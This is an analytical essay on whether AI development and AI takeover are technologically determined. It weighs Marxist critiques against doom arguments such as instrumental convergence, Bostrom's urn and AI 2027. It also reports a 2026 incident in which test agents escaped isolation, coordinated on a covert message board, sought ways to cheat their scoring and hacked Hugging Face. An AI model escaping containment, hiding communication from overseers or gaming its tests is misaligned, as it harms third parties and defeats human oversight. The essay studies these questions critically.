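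His critics reply that numerical control was better for the most demanding work. Some aircraft parts had curved surfaces that no machinist could cut accurately by hand, so there would have been no good performance to record. Programmers could also correct a tape without making the part again. These objections are serious, but they apply most strongly to aircraft, and ordinary workshops mostly made simpler things. The Air Force's need for such parts was also political, because it came from the Cold War, so a technical advantage does not remove the Air Force's influence as the funder.

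The critics have a stronger case about what happened next. Noble himself found that factories still needed experienced machinists, who could hear that a cut was going wrong and stop the machine before it ruined an expensive part. Paul Adler and Bryan Borys reviewed the research in 1989 and concluded that numerical control had tended, on balance, to raise the skills workers needed. On later computer-controlled machines, many operators wrote or edited the programs themselves. The Air Force's money strongly influenced which technology American industry got, but managers had much less success in controlling how it affected their workers.

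### Three claims about AI

Critics who want to explain AI through political economy rather than through the technology itself need to show that investors direct AI research, owners direct its use, and competition constrains those owners.

The strongest evidence is for the influence of investors. According to Bloomberg figures in Janata Weekly's *The Fetishism of AI*, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Alphabet and Meta raised their combined capital spending from $150 billion in 2022 to $360 billion in 2025, and planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. (Fetishism is Marx's term for treating a relation between people as if it were a power belonging to a thing.) Tom's Hardware put the 2026 plans at about $725 billion after the companies' first-quarter results. Spending on this scale certainly influences the kinds of AI that researchers can develop. To show that investors changed the direction of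 AI, as Noble tried to do for machine tools, critics would also have to identify a promising approach that lost out for lack of money.

Owners decide whether to sell an AI system, who may use it, and whether it assists employees or replaces them. Suvin (2024), in *I Am Afraid of AI*, argues that this power belongs to major corporations and states because only they can afford the infrastructure to deploy such models at scale. The argument is strong for existing products. It is weaker against doom writers who predict that a misaligned superintelligence would escape its owners' control, because ownership matters only while owners can still control the system.

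Competition can make owners do things they would prefer not to do. Marx argued in 1847 that an inventor's extra profit lasts only until rivals catch up, and Cohen thought that the market imposes accumulation on owners as well as on workers. In *Capital*, Marx gave the example of 26 pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, that asked in 1863 for a law to limit children's working hours because competition prevented them from limiting the hours voluntarily.

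This claim is a problem for critics who also blame the people in charge. The more tightly competition constrains the owners of AI companies, the less their personal choices matter, and a strict version of the claim repeats the development claim with the market in place of technology. A looser version leaves executives more responsible but makes capitalism a weaker explanation. *The Fetishism of AI* calls the largest companies "giant monopolistic entities", and a real monopolist would be free to slow down. The potters' petition suggests that even strong competitive pressure need not be permanent, since a law that binds every firm removes the penalty for restraint.

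### Marxists and doom writers compared

A Marxist who gives primacy to the productive forces can be more of a determinist than someone who expects AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares make a very strong effects claim, but their campaign for an international halt implies that they reject the development claim. On Cohen's theory, a society that permanently blocked a large increase in productive power would be keeping relations of production that fetter its productive forces, and rational people would eventually change those relations. Such a Marxist therefore has reason to expect both that advanced AI will arrive and that it will reshape society.

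However, Cohen's theory describes long-run tendencies and does not imply that any particular machine must be built. Cohen also assumes that people develop technology because it helps them satisfy their wants. A system that killed its users would not do that, and rational people who understood the danger would have good reason to refuse it. People might still build it by mistake, or because a few of them expected to keep the profits while everyone shared the risk.

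Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, holds a similar view of history without the Marxism. Keller, a self-described "technodeterminist", believes that one can predict much of a society's nature from how it produces things, and fears AI for that reason. Yet Keller also thinks people can influence how an outcome comes about even when they cannot prevent it. Britain was always going to lose its empire, for example, but Canada became independent gradually and peacefully, while independence in India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

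Keller fears that governments that no longer need their citizens' work will have little reason to treat them well. Cohen had reasoned the same way about slavery and computers but reached a hopeful conclusion, because he assumed that advanced production would always need educated workers.

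## Where determinism enters the doom arguments

The argument for a sudden AI takeover has five premises: (1) AI research continues; (2) it eventually produces systems that surpass people in nearly all intellectual work; (3) those systems pursue goals that do not match human ones; (4) almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to gain power and avoid shutdown; and (5) people cannot correct a system once it acts on those reasons. Anyone who accepts all five should expect humanity to lose control of its future, but only some of the premises are determinist.

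| Premise | Which claim it belongs to |
|---|---|
| Research continues | Development claim, if it continues whatever people choose |
| Systems come to surpass people | Neither, because it concerns what research could achieve |
| Their goals do not match ours | Effects claim, if it holds whoever builds them |
| Almost any goal gives reasons to seek power | Effects claim |
| People cannot correct the systems | Partly the effects claim, because it also depends on how well people prepare |

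Many doom writers warn that disaster will follow if companies continue their research. This warning becomes the development claim only when someone adds that the companies can't or won't stop. The premise about superhuman ability concerns what is technically possible, not what will be built. An engineer in the 1950s could believe that a nuclear-powered aircraft would fly and also that no government would ever put one into service.

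Critics often attack the premise that people could not correct a hostile system. Leigh Phillips's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Jacobin, 2026) reports that the magazine publisher Nathan Robinson asked in September 2026 how extinction would happen. Doom writers suggest that a system might copy itself to other computers, take over laboratories or weapons, or pay people to do what it cannot. Yudkowsky adds that nobody needs to know the route to predict the outcome, just as a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without knowing which moves will do it. But both chess players see the whole board and start with the same pieces, whereas an AI would start with few physical resources and would need time to experiment.

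The argument can also be made with probabilities. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave each step a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened. He gave 65% to suitably advanced AI being feasible by 2070, 80% to strong incentives to build it, 40% to safe systems being much harder to build than dangerous ones that still looked attractive, 65% to very costly failures, 40% to failures that disempower humanity, and 95% to this being an existential catastrophe. Their product is about 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%. The figures are guesses, but the argument is not fatalist, and it includes the incentives of companies and governments as a separate step.

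### Why almost any goal might lead to power

Bostrom argued that intelligence and goals are independent, so a more intelligent machine need not be kinder. He combined this with instrumental convergence, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had set out in 2008. A system is more likely to reach its final goal, whatever that is, if it keeps running, keeps the same goal, becomes more capable and has more resources. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee. The robot has a reason to disable its off switch even if it places no value on its own existence, because it can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off.

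Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a limited version of this in 2021. In their mathematical model, keeping options open is the better choice for most possible goals. Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best for its goal, staying on is the best choice in three cases out of four. If staying on leaves 99 outcomes open, it is best in 99 cases out of 100.

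The theorem describes ideal decision-makers whose goals are in effect drawn at random. Developers do not choose goals at random, and training does not produce ideal decision-makers. Turner himself has warned against using the result as evidence about trained systems. A system's reason to seek power can also be weak. A system with ten minutes to sort some files would gain little from taking power, and one whose attempt would probably fail might do better by cooperating.

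Instrumental convergence is the argument's purest claim about the effects of technology, because it does not depend on who owns the machine. But it applies only to systems that pursue goals in the outside world, so people can still decide whether to build them.

### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom came closest to the development claim with his technological completion conjecture in *Superintelligence*. It states that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. The conjecture leaves open which designs will provide those capabilities. It implies, for example, that people will find some way to talk over long distances, but not that they will invent the telephone.

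The condition is very demanding, because it requires research in general to cease. If a society refuses one dangerous line of research but continues others, the conjecture implies that the refusal cannot last forever. The conjecture also has no deadline, so historical evidence cannot easily count against it. If nobody has built something after 500 years, a believer can always reply that nobody has built it yet. For the same reason, the conjecture is of very little help in predicting whether companies will build superintelligence this decade.

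In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argued that even if people were bound to develop every possible technology, they could still reduce the danger by influencing the order of inventions. A society is safer if it develops a vaccine before someone makes the virus, so it should try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones.

In the same paper he compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagined a world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon from a few household materials. Physics happened to make such weapons difficult to build, but nobody knew that in advance.

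Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing terrible acts, countries cannot reliably solve their common problems, and a few people want to cause destruction. This is a claim about technology's effects, and it depends on a political condition. An invention that would ruin a world with weak institutions might do far less damage if institutions were strong. Critics may dislike the policing and global government that Bostrom thinks could be necessary, but they can't fairly say he thinks institutions make no difference.

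### Anyone and if

In the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "anyone" expresses the effects claim, and "if" leaves room for the halt they campaign for. They therefore belong beside Lynn White in the earlier table.

Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to systems built with methods and knowledge similar to today's. They think the outcome depends on the method, regardless of who the developer is. Engineers train a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than by writing goals into it, so it may pursue something only loosely related to what earned the high scores. They compare this to human evolution. People evolved a taste for sugar because it supplied energy, then invented sweeteners that taste like sugar but supply almost none.

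The comparison makes it plausible that training can go wrong, but it is less convincing as evidence that training must go wrong. Evolution could not inspect people's brains or foresee the sweeteners, while developers can examine a system, test it in new situations and train it again. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a sufficiently intelligent system would recognise the tests and behave well until it no longer had to. If that is right, better testing would not solve the problem, but it is also hard to say what evidence would show that a system is safe.

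Their own institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a partly economic account of where dangerous goals come from. In *The Problem* (2025), MIRI explains that AI companies are deliberately trying to make their models pursue goals because such behaviour is economically useful. If so, the mismatch between AI goals and human ones depends on what customers pay for as well as on how training works. The risk might be lower if customers wanted only machines that answer questions, although somebody could still turn such a machine into an agent.

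### The two endings of *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. By autumn 2027, its researchers have evidence that their newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. A whistleblower leaks this to the press. A committee of company leaders and government officials must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4, knowing that a Chinese rival is only a few months behind.

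In one ending, the committee continues. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the company, and by 2030 AI systems have killed almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the committee slows down, brings in outside experts and replaces Agent-4 with systems whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, and a small group controls an extraordinarily powerful technology.

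Because the outcome depends on a human decision, the scenario does not make the strong effects claim that superintelligence kills everyone, whoever builds it and however carefully. It comes closer to the development claim, since competition with China drives the story towards superintelligence and it arrives in both endings. The committee's choice affects how safely people build it, but not whether they do. In this respect *AI 2027* is more determinist than *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, although readers usually find the book more extreme. However, Kokotajlo and his co-authors offered a plausible sequence of events, not a theory that history must take this course.

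### Two studies of the assumptions

These texts are a small part of the literature. To find out what academic writers assume, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of peer-reviewed research, in September 2024. They found 233 items on AI and existential risk. Removing duplicates and reading abstracts left 110 papers, and closer reading left 81. At least two of the three researchers read each paper and recorded how it defined AI, how it treated time and probability, and which material, economic and institutional conditions it discussed.

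They found that almost none of the papers discussed such conditions. Most treated AI as a stand-alone agent and its growing abilities as a given, which the researchers call a "technological determinist worldview". Many papers estimated the probability or date of a catastrophe, and one concluded that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Among the exceptions, the philosopher David Thorstad argued that resource shortages and the laws of physics would slow the growth of AI's abilities. Another author compared uncontrollable AI to the corporate market, which already influences people solely to earn a return on capital.

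This is good evidence that academic writers on existential risk neglect chips, money and ownership, but not that they think these things are irrelevant. A paper on whether people could contain a superintelligence may leave out the electricity supply because it falls outside the paper's question. The omission matters more when an author predicts a date, because the date depends on somebody paying for the work.

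Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that critical writers seem to publish outside the two databases. Many doom writers do too, and their best-known works are books and online essays. *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared after the search, so the study does not cover them.

In *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three texts: MIRI's *The Problem*, the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded. They asked what future each text describes, who wins and loses in it, what role science and technology play, and how much people can change the outcome. They concluded that all three texts are deterministic. MIRI expects catastrophe, and DAIR expects AI to reinforce existing inequalities, unless people follow the course each recommends.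 Andreessen expects technology and free markets to bring prosperity.

The comparison usefully shows that critics of industry can also make confident predictions, as boyd had observed. But the researchers set a low bar for determinism. They call MIRI's account "explicitly fatalistic" while reporting that it asks governments to halt or strictly control the technology. Warning that disaster will follow unless governments act is not fatalism. DAIR is an even less suitable example because it explicitly defends people's right not to build harmful systems. The researchers describe their work as a snapshot, and one text per group can't show how common these attitudes are.

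The objection that survives is that MIRI offers too few choices. It presents a choice between a global halt and disaster, and barely discusses other measures, such as slower deployment or stricter rules for the most dangerous uses. Whether it is right to dismiss them depends on how strong the effects claim is.

### Can a language model have goals?

The British writer Richard Seymour disputes the effects claim's starting premise that an AI has goals. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), he argues that a large language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. He describes it as a fixed mathematical function that a computer runs each time someone uses it, with no inner life and no active existence between uses. Any purposes in it, he argues, are those of the people who designed it.

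Seymour accepts that researchers may find it useful to talk about a model's goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, which means predicting what a thing will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. In Seymour's view, such a goal is only a name for a regular pattern of behaviour. He accuses doom writers of treating this name as a real cause that generates further goals, such as survival and acquiring resources. The mistake he describes resembles fetishism in Marx's sense, since it attributes human purposes to an object.

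Versions of this view are common on the left. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* collects examples from several left-wing magazines and from the writer Cory Doctorow, who called AI a "word guessing program".

Defenders of the takeover argument can accept almost everything Seymour says about inner life. Their argument requires only goal-directed behaviour, meaning that a system finds ways to reach a result under varying conditions. AlphaZero, a program DeepMind presented in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules and the results of its games. It learned to protect its queen because players who lose their queen usually lose the game. AlphaZero is no more conscious than a thermostat, but it acquired an intermediate aim that its programmers had not given it.

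Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *The Hugging Face Incident*, written before Seymour's essay, explains why language models might go the same way. Early models learned to predict the next word and mostly imitated people. Companies then wanted agents, models that use tools to carry out long tasks, so they added training that rewards success at programming, hacking and games. *AI 2027*, which Alexander co-wrote, predicted that this added training would produce systems that pursue success in ways their makers did not intend.

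This reply is weaker against Seymour's point about persistence than against his point about inner life. A chess program protects its queen for one game and does not plan beyond it. A takeover would require a system, or many copies of it, to pursue roughly the same aim for weeks or years and in situations unlike its training. Developers can make agents more persistent by giving them memory and letting them leave notes for one another. Whether their aims would stay stable for long enough is an empirical question, and the events of 2026 provided some early evidence.

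### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems and had switched off some of the safeguards that normally prevent hacking. It meant to keep the agents in environments isolated from one another and from the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers.

OpenAI gave a team from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, six days to examine limited records. The team found that about 1,200 agents had used a covert message board, posting more than 70,000 messages, according to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*. Some had received impossible tasks and were looking for ways to cheat. About 700 took part in the attack. In its August 2026 report, METR judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored,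 and less to steal the answers.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes that she had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately or descended from a single one, not hundreds working in teams. The agents' hacking skill was less surprising. *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Barry, 2026) notes that Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, already expected leading models to be able to carry out such an attack, based on benchmarks and expert assessments.

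Other incidents soon came to light. According to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its agents had hacked other companies, and Meta disclosed one. Researchers also found that OpenAI's agents had uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a widely used store of code. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had been there but called their actions benign. Researchers discovered about 18,000 messages between OpenAI agents on an obscure German wiki, the earliest from May. Separately, agents raised their own access rights and attacked OpenAI's internal networks, but this fell outside the period that METR and Redwood could examine.

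These events support the premise that an AI's goals can differ from those its makers intended. They also show agents acquiring access and resources as a means to a narrow end, as instrumental convergence predicts. They are harder to reconcile with its prediction that agents will try to preserve themselves. CBS News reports that agents pressed one another to accept "permadeath" for what they called the collective, even if their own tasks suffered. A defender could say that the group's success had become the goal and the individual agents were only means to it. But in that case the agents were preserving a shared aim, and doom writers who picture a single machine guarding its own existence would need to revise that picture.

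The break-in is weak evidence that people cannot correct such systems. OpenAI discovered its agents' part in it only several days after Hugging Face reported the attack, which is alarming. But it was then able to act against the agents, which had left tens of thousands of messages that investigators could read. Cotra wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". It isn't clear what that percentage measures, but she has good reason to worry that later agents might hide their tracks better.

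### Careless companies or dangerous agents?

Some critics blame OpenAI and the conditions of the test. According to the summary of his essay in Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), Seymour argues that the company connected its models to tools, relaxed the restrictions and got the behaviour it had set them up to produce. Higgins (2026) writes in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents and that they followed a logical path to an outside server. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Hindustan Times in *‘Primarily a PR story’* that OpenAI was promoting the story to make its technology look powerful and worth investing in.

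On this reading, commercial pressure is the deeper cause. Companies racing to release new models have reasons to test quickly, run many agents at once and spend too little on isolating them. This fits Coxon's description of the industry. However, none of these critics shows that haste or a shortage of money caused the weak isolation at OpenAI. Investigators would need to know who approved the test, what warnings they had received and what deadline they were working to before they could establish that.

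The critics' account explains how the agents got the opportunity by showing why safeguards were off, why so many agents were running, and why the company was slow to notice. It also explains why the danger could shrink without any change in the underlying technology. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that by early September OpenAI had announced changes to its research infrastructure, testing and monitoring.

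A containment failure can explain how the agents got the opportunity, but not what they did with it. OpenAI did not ask them to form teams or set up a secret message board, and Phillips writes in Jacobin that they had explicit instructions not to use the internet. Alexander accepts that the agents were in some sense only doing what OpenAI told them to, but replies that doom writers always expected misalignment to work this way. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, for example, also follows its instructions.

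The agents' training and OpenAI's management were therefore both necessary causes. To assess the effects claim, we need to know whether other owners would have had the same trouble. Three companies reported escapes, which suggests that the problem is not peculiar to OpenAI. But all three are large American firms that train similar systems for similar customers and compete with one another, so we can't tell from their shared experience how much the technology contributed and how much the market did. A better comparison would include a public laboratory with no product to sell, or a company that isolates its agents much more strictly, though it would still test only the weak form of the effects claim.

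### What 2026 did to El Louadi's critique

In late November 2025, El Louadi (2025), a management scholar at the University of Tunis, argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that the available evidence refuted both *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He wrote that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness or lethal misalignment that resists correction. He concluded that talk of existential risk mainly distracts people from surveillance and the concentration of computing power in a few companies.

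El Louadi's claim about strategy now looks weakest. Hundreds of the July 2026 agents coordinated a covert plan that nobody had given them. Whether they had "awareness" is debatable, but the takeover argument depends on their conduct. El Louadi also argued that models tend to flatter their users, and that this deference is the opposite of what instrumental convergence predicts. But the same kind of model can evidently flatter a user in conversation and break its instructions to get a better test score. His assurance that standard techniques were reducing catastrophic failures by orders of magnitude every year looks much too optimistic after escapes at three leading companies.

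His claim about self-improvement still partly holds. He wrote that human researchers had made every major advance of the previous three years and controlled the process at every stage. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to make these ratings, and people still supervise the work. No one has yet observed an AI improving itself without human help, but we can no longer safely say that people do all the important steps.

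El Louadi's graphs were weak evidence even in 2025. One shows steady progress with no sudden acceleration, but it plots what a known formula predicts from the growth in computing power, not measured performance. The line is smooth because the formula produces a smooth curve. Another shows that annual spending on research rose from $52 billion to $250 billion while annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But gains on any test shrink as scores approach 100%, whether or not research is becoming less productive.

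He also misdescribes *AI 2027*. He writes that both works predict almost certain ruin, but in one ending of *AI 2027* people keep control. He also writes that both pay minimal attention to economics, but competition for computing power and the rivalry between the United States and China drive much of the scenario. He is right that no one has observed a superintelligence or a lethal takeover, and he acknowledges that his data, which stop in 2025, do not rule out faster progress later.

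## Whether advanced AI is bound to be built

Few people make the development claim as boldly as the founders of Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate every job in the economy. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream that runs down into a valley despite any barriers people put in its way. They expect humanity to develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order, in roughly the same way", whatever anyone decides now. They write about AI that replaces workers entirely, not superintelligence, but their argument, if sound, applies to any AI that would give its owners a large advantage.

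Mechanize's founders welcome full automation. They think it would bring new medicines, much longer lives and great wealth, and that people should hurry it along. Because they also accept the claim that advanced AI is bound to be built, that claim is not particular to doom narratives. Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect advanced AI to cause extinction, reject it.

The most detailed reply is Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism*, which likens Mechanize's view to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born whether they will be saved. Drago thinks the view appeals to engineers because it leaves nobody to blame. He also notes that Barnett had earlier guessed there was a one in three chance that, within 20 years, wages would fall below what a person needs to survive. Mechanize expects taxes, investments and charity to support people if that happens. Both sides have a commercial interest,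 since Mechanize's essay ends with a job advertisement and Drago's startup, Workshop Labs, is building the alternative he recommends, AI that helps individuals keep a place in the economy.

### Inventions that arrive more than once

Heilbroner used simultaneous invention as evidence for technological determinism in 1967, and Mechanize's founders, Barnett and colleagues, add more cases. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed almost identical telephone designs at the US patent office. For AI, Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

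These cases show that individual inventors are replaceable. If Bell had given up, Americans would probably have had Gray's telephone at about the same time, and a researcher who resigns from an AI company can't expect that alone to stop superintelligence. But Bell and Gray lived in the same country, were both trying to improve the telegraph, and could both hope to get rich from a patent. Their inventing the telephone at about the same time is much weaker evidence about a society without patents or telegraph companies, or one that banned telephones.

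Invention doesn't always follow quickly once it becomes possible, either. *Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog article by AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, lists several exceptions. People had been weaving for about 5,000 years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. In England, investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Early work on neural networks, the method behind today's AI models, may also have lost decades because money and hardware went to programs that followed hand-written rules. By comparison, GPT-4 is a single example from a period when investors were already spending heavily.

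Drago accepts that each technology depends on earlier ones, but argues that people at a given level of knowledge can still choose what to work on first. They need not develop tools for attacking computers before tools for defending them, for example. He also points out that AI owes much to choices that made little commercial sense at the time. Google published the design behind modern language models instead of keeping it secret, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donors who expected no return.

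The economist Matt Clancy takes a middle position, which Progress Forum's *Are Technologies Inevitable?* summarises. He suspects that a different history would have changed the timing, order and details of inventions but eventually produced similar kinds of technology. The flying shuttle fits this view because it was invented, though very late. But timing and order are most of what matters to someone worried about superintelligence, as in Bostrom's example of the vaccine and the virus, and Clancy's view allows that people could change both.

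### Societies that developed apart

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been developing separately from Europeans for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated fields, cities on rectangular grids, currency, cotton cloth, standing armies and tax officials. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, so societies that face similar problems arrive at similar technologies.

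The wheel is a difficult case for technological determinists. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but not on carts. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull a cart. Drago replies that people can push a wheelbarrow, and that the Incas had llamas but used them to carry loads, not pull carts. He argues that if the wheel was the better technology, societies do not always adopt the best one.

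A determinist could answer that a loaded llama is better than a cart on steep mountain paths. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test. If the efficient solution depends on the terrain, the animals and what people already know, determinists have to specify the relevant conditions in advance. Otherwise the theory can explain any difference between two societies after the fact. Techniques that societies lost, such as Roman concrete, raise a similar problem. A determinist can say that people eventually recovered the recipe, but a prediction with no deadline is as hard to refute here as in Bostrom's completion conjecture.

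A determinist could also argue that ancient societies are irrelevant to modern technology, but in *No True Scotland*, Maas looks for a principled reason to exclude them and finds none. Cahokia, for example, was a large settlement on the Mississippi with a complex hierarchy but no writing. Its failure to lead to an industrial revolution isn't a good reason to dismiss it, since most societies with writing didn't lead to one either. Historians also disagree about whether coal, printing, population or a culture of improvement mattered most in starting the Industrial Revolution, so they can't say with confidence which older techniques were dead ends.

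Heilbroner had a better reason for treating modern societies separately. He thought capitalism acts as an "economic force field" that makes technical change easier to explain in the nineteenth-century United States than in ancient China or Rome. Today's AI companies are strongly subject to the same economic forces, so Cahokia is weak evidence of what they will do. But a determinist who relies on Heilbroner's point is making a claim about markets and has given up the claim that technology follows its own logic.

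### Technologies that people gave up

Barnett and his fellow Mechanize founders concede that people have restrained some technologies, but argue that this happens only when a substitute is available or the benefits are slow to arrive. When a technology offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, they write, governments may delay or regulate it but will not prevent it. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored printing presses without stopping Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government classified strong encryption as a munition, but the software spread over the internet.

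In all these cases, the technology already existed and governments were trying to stop it from spreading. A smuggler could hide a drawing, and a programmer could post encryption code online. Training a leading AI model takes data centres that cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide, so a government has a better chance of stopping the training than of recalling a stolen model.

Nuclear power shows how much politics can matter when there is a substitute. Germany closed its reactors, while France came to rely on them for most of its electricity, a difference that is hard to explain by technology alone. The research group AI Impacts included nuclear power in its research on why people hold back from technologies they have strong incentives to use (Korzekwa, 2023, *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*). However, Germany had other sources of electricity, and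 countries that give up advanced AI might have no equally good substitute.

Drago thinks people can create a substitute for full automation. Solar and wind power were once far too expensive to compete with coal, but became cheap after governments subsidised them and manufacturers gained experience. He hopes that AI tools for assisting workers could improve in the same way and compete with machines that replace workers. But solar panels and coal plants both produce electricity, whereas Mechanize's founders argue that a tool can never do what full automation does. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, while a factory can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. Drago admits he can't guarantee that his approach would work.

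Human cloning looks like a clear success for restraint. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and 30 years later nobody has credibly reported cloning a person. Mechanize's founders reply that a clone takes decades to grow up, so no country has lost much by waiting. So cloning is weak evidence about a technology that brings quick returns. But it shows that a taboo can hold across rival countries for a generation, and a delay that long would be very valuable to people trying to make AI safe. The taboo also has legal force beyond the West. A Chinese court imprisoned the scientist He Jiankui in 2019 after he edited the genes of human embryos that were later born.

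Mechanize's founders consider nuclear weapons the real test, since nothing else is nearly as powerful. In Verfassungsblog, Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or started, and finds that they gave up most of them. The world's stockpile has also fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. This record is better than Mechanize's theory predicts, but the most powerful states kept their weapons, and several others gave up their programmes under American pressure or in return for American protection. Restraint spread because a few countries could reward and punish the rest, and nobody has such power over the United States or China.

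The record on biological weapons is also mixed. The United States ended its offensive programme in 1969, and a treaty banned such weapons in 1972. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its own programme, which it could do because the treaty provided for no inspectors. The United States gave up a weapon without being conquered, which a strict determinist would not expect, but it still had nuclear weapons to rely on.

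It is unclear how common such cases are. Maas has gathered about 160 candidates, but many need further investigation, and some may be projects that would never have worked. One of his examples is the electric car, which held a substantial share of the American market around 1900. He suggests that it lost partly because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine, though poor batteries may be a simpler explanation. However, people probably underestimate how much restraint there has been, because they remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop more readily than those that nobody built, such as Edward Teller's plan for a bomb some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

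Maas himself doubts that AI will be easy to restrain. States found it easier to give up technologies that required many years of work without profit, that a single institution controlled, or that the public disliked. AI companies can sell each new model, and several of them compete. These commercial pressures are a more serious obstacle to restraint than any general law of invention.

Drago complains that Mechanize's position can't be refuted, because its founders can always say that a technology people gave up offered no decisive advantage. That is a fair criticism of how they treat the past. But they say in advance that AI does offer such an advantage and that people will build it. That prediction could turn out to be wrong, though they set no date for judging it.

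### Predictions that raise money

The political theorist Jodi Dean argues that predictions of inevitability help bring about what they predict. Technology executives need investors to pay billions for a product whose uses are still unclear. In *The inevitability fetish*, she writes that they get the money by saying advanced AI is coming anyway, so the only question is who will get there first. The money then buys the data, chips and energy that make the prediction more likely to come true. Jedlička's social singularity works similarly, but Dean also explains who benefits from the expectation.

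She also notes that talk of inevitability conflates the claims that nobody can stop AI, that nobody should, and that everyone should build and adopt it as fast as possible. Most people accept that death is inevitable without concluding that they should hasten it. Mechanize's essay argues from "will" to "should", although the company's founders also give separate reasons for thinking that automation would be good.

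The history of AI supports part of Dean's argument. In the early 1990s DARPA, the US military's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to develop machines that think and moved money to more practical computing, according to Verfassungsblog. There was more than one such "AI winter", in which disappointed funders withdrew and progress slowed. Confidence therefore affects how fast the field moves. But AI recovered from every winter, and she offers no evidence about how much of today's investment depends on the belief that advanced AI is inevitable and how much on sales.

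To explain executives' behaviour, she suggests that technological determinism covers up a belief about human nature, that people who can gain wealth and power will do so. If that belief is true, advanced AI may still be bound to be built because of how people behave, as the phrase "if we don't build it, someone else will" implies, even if nothing in the technology itself makes it inevitable.

### Competition as the cause

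Dafoe turned this idea into a theory, which he calls military-economic adaptationism. Societies try out different tools and ways of organising themselves, and some of these make a society richer or stronger in war. That society's rivals then have to copy them or risk losing markets, territory or independence. After enough time, most surviving societies use the powerful technologies, whether or not their people wanted them. As in natural selection, no one needs to plan the result.

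In Japan, for example, the Tokugawa shoguns kept firearms under tight control for about 250 years. Maas lists this as a case of restraint, though historians argue over how close it came to a ban. The controls lasted while Japan was at peace and faced no serious foreign threat. Within a few decades of the arrival of American warships in 1853, Japan had built a modern army and navy. Whether Japan appears to have chosen its own technology or been forced to catch up therefore depends on whether a historian stops at 1800 or continues to 1900.

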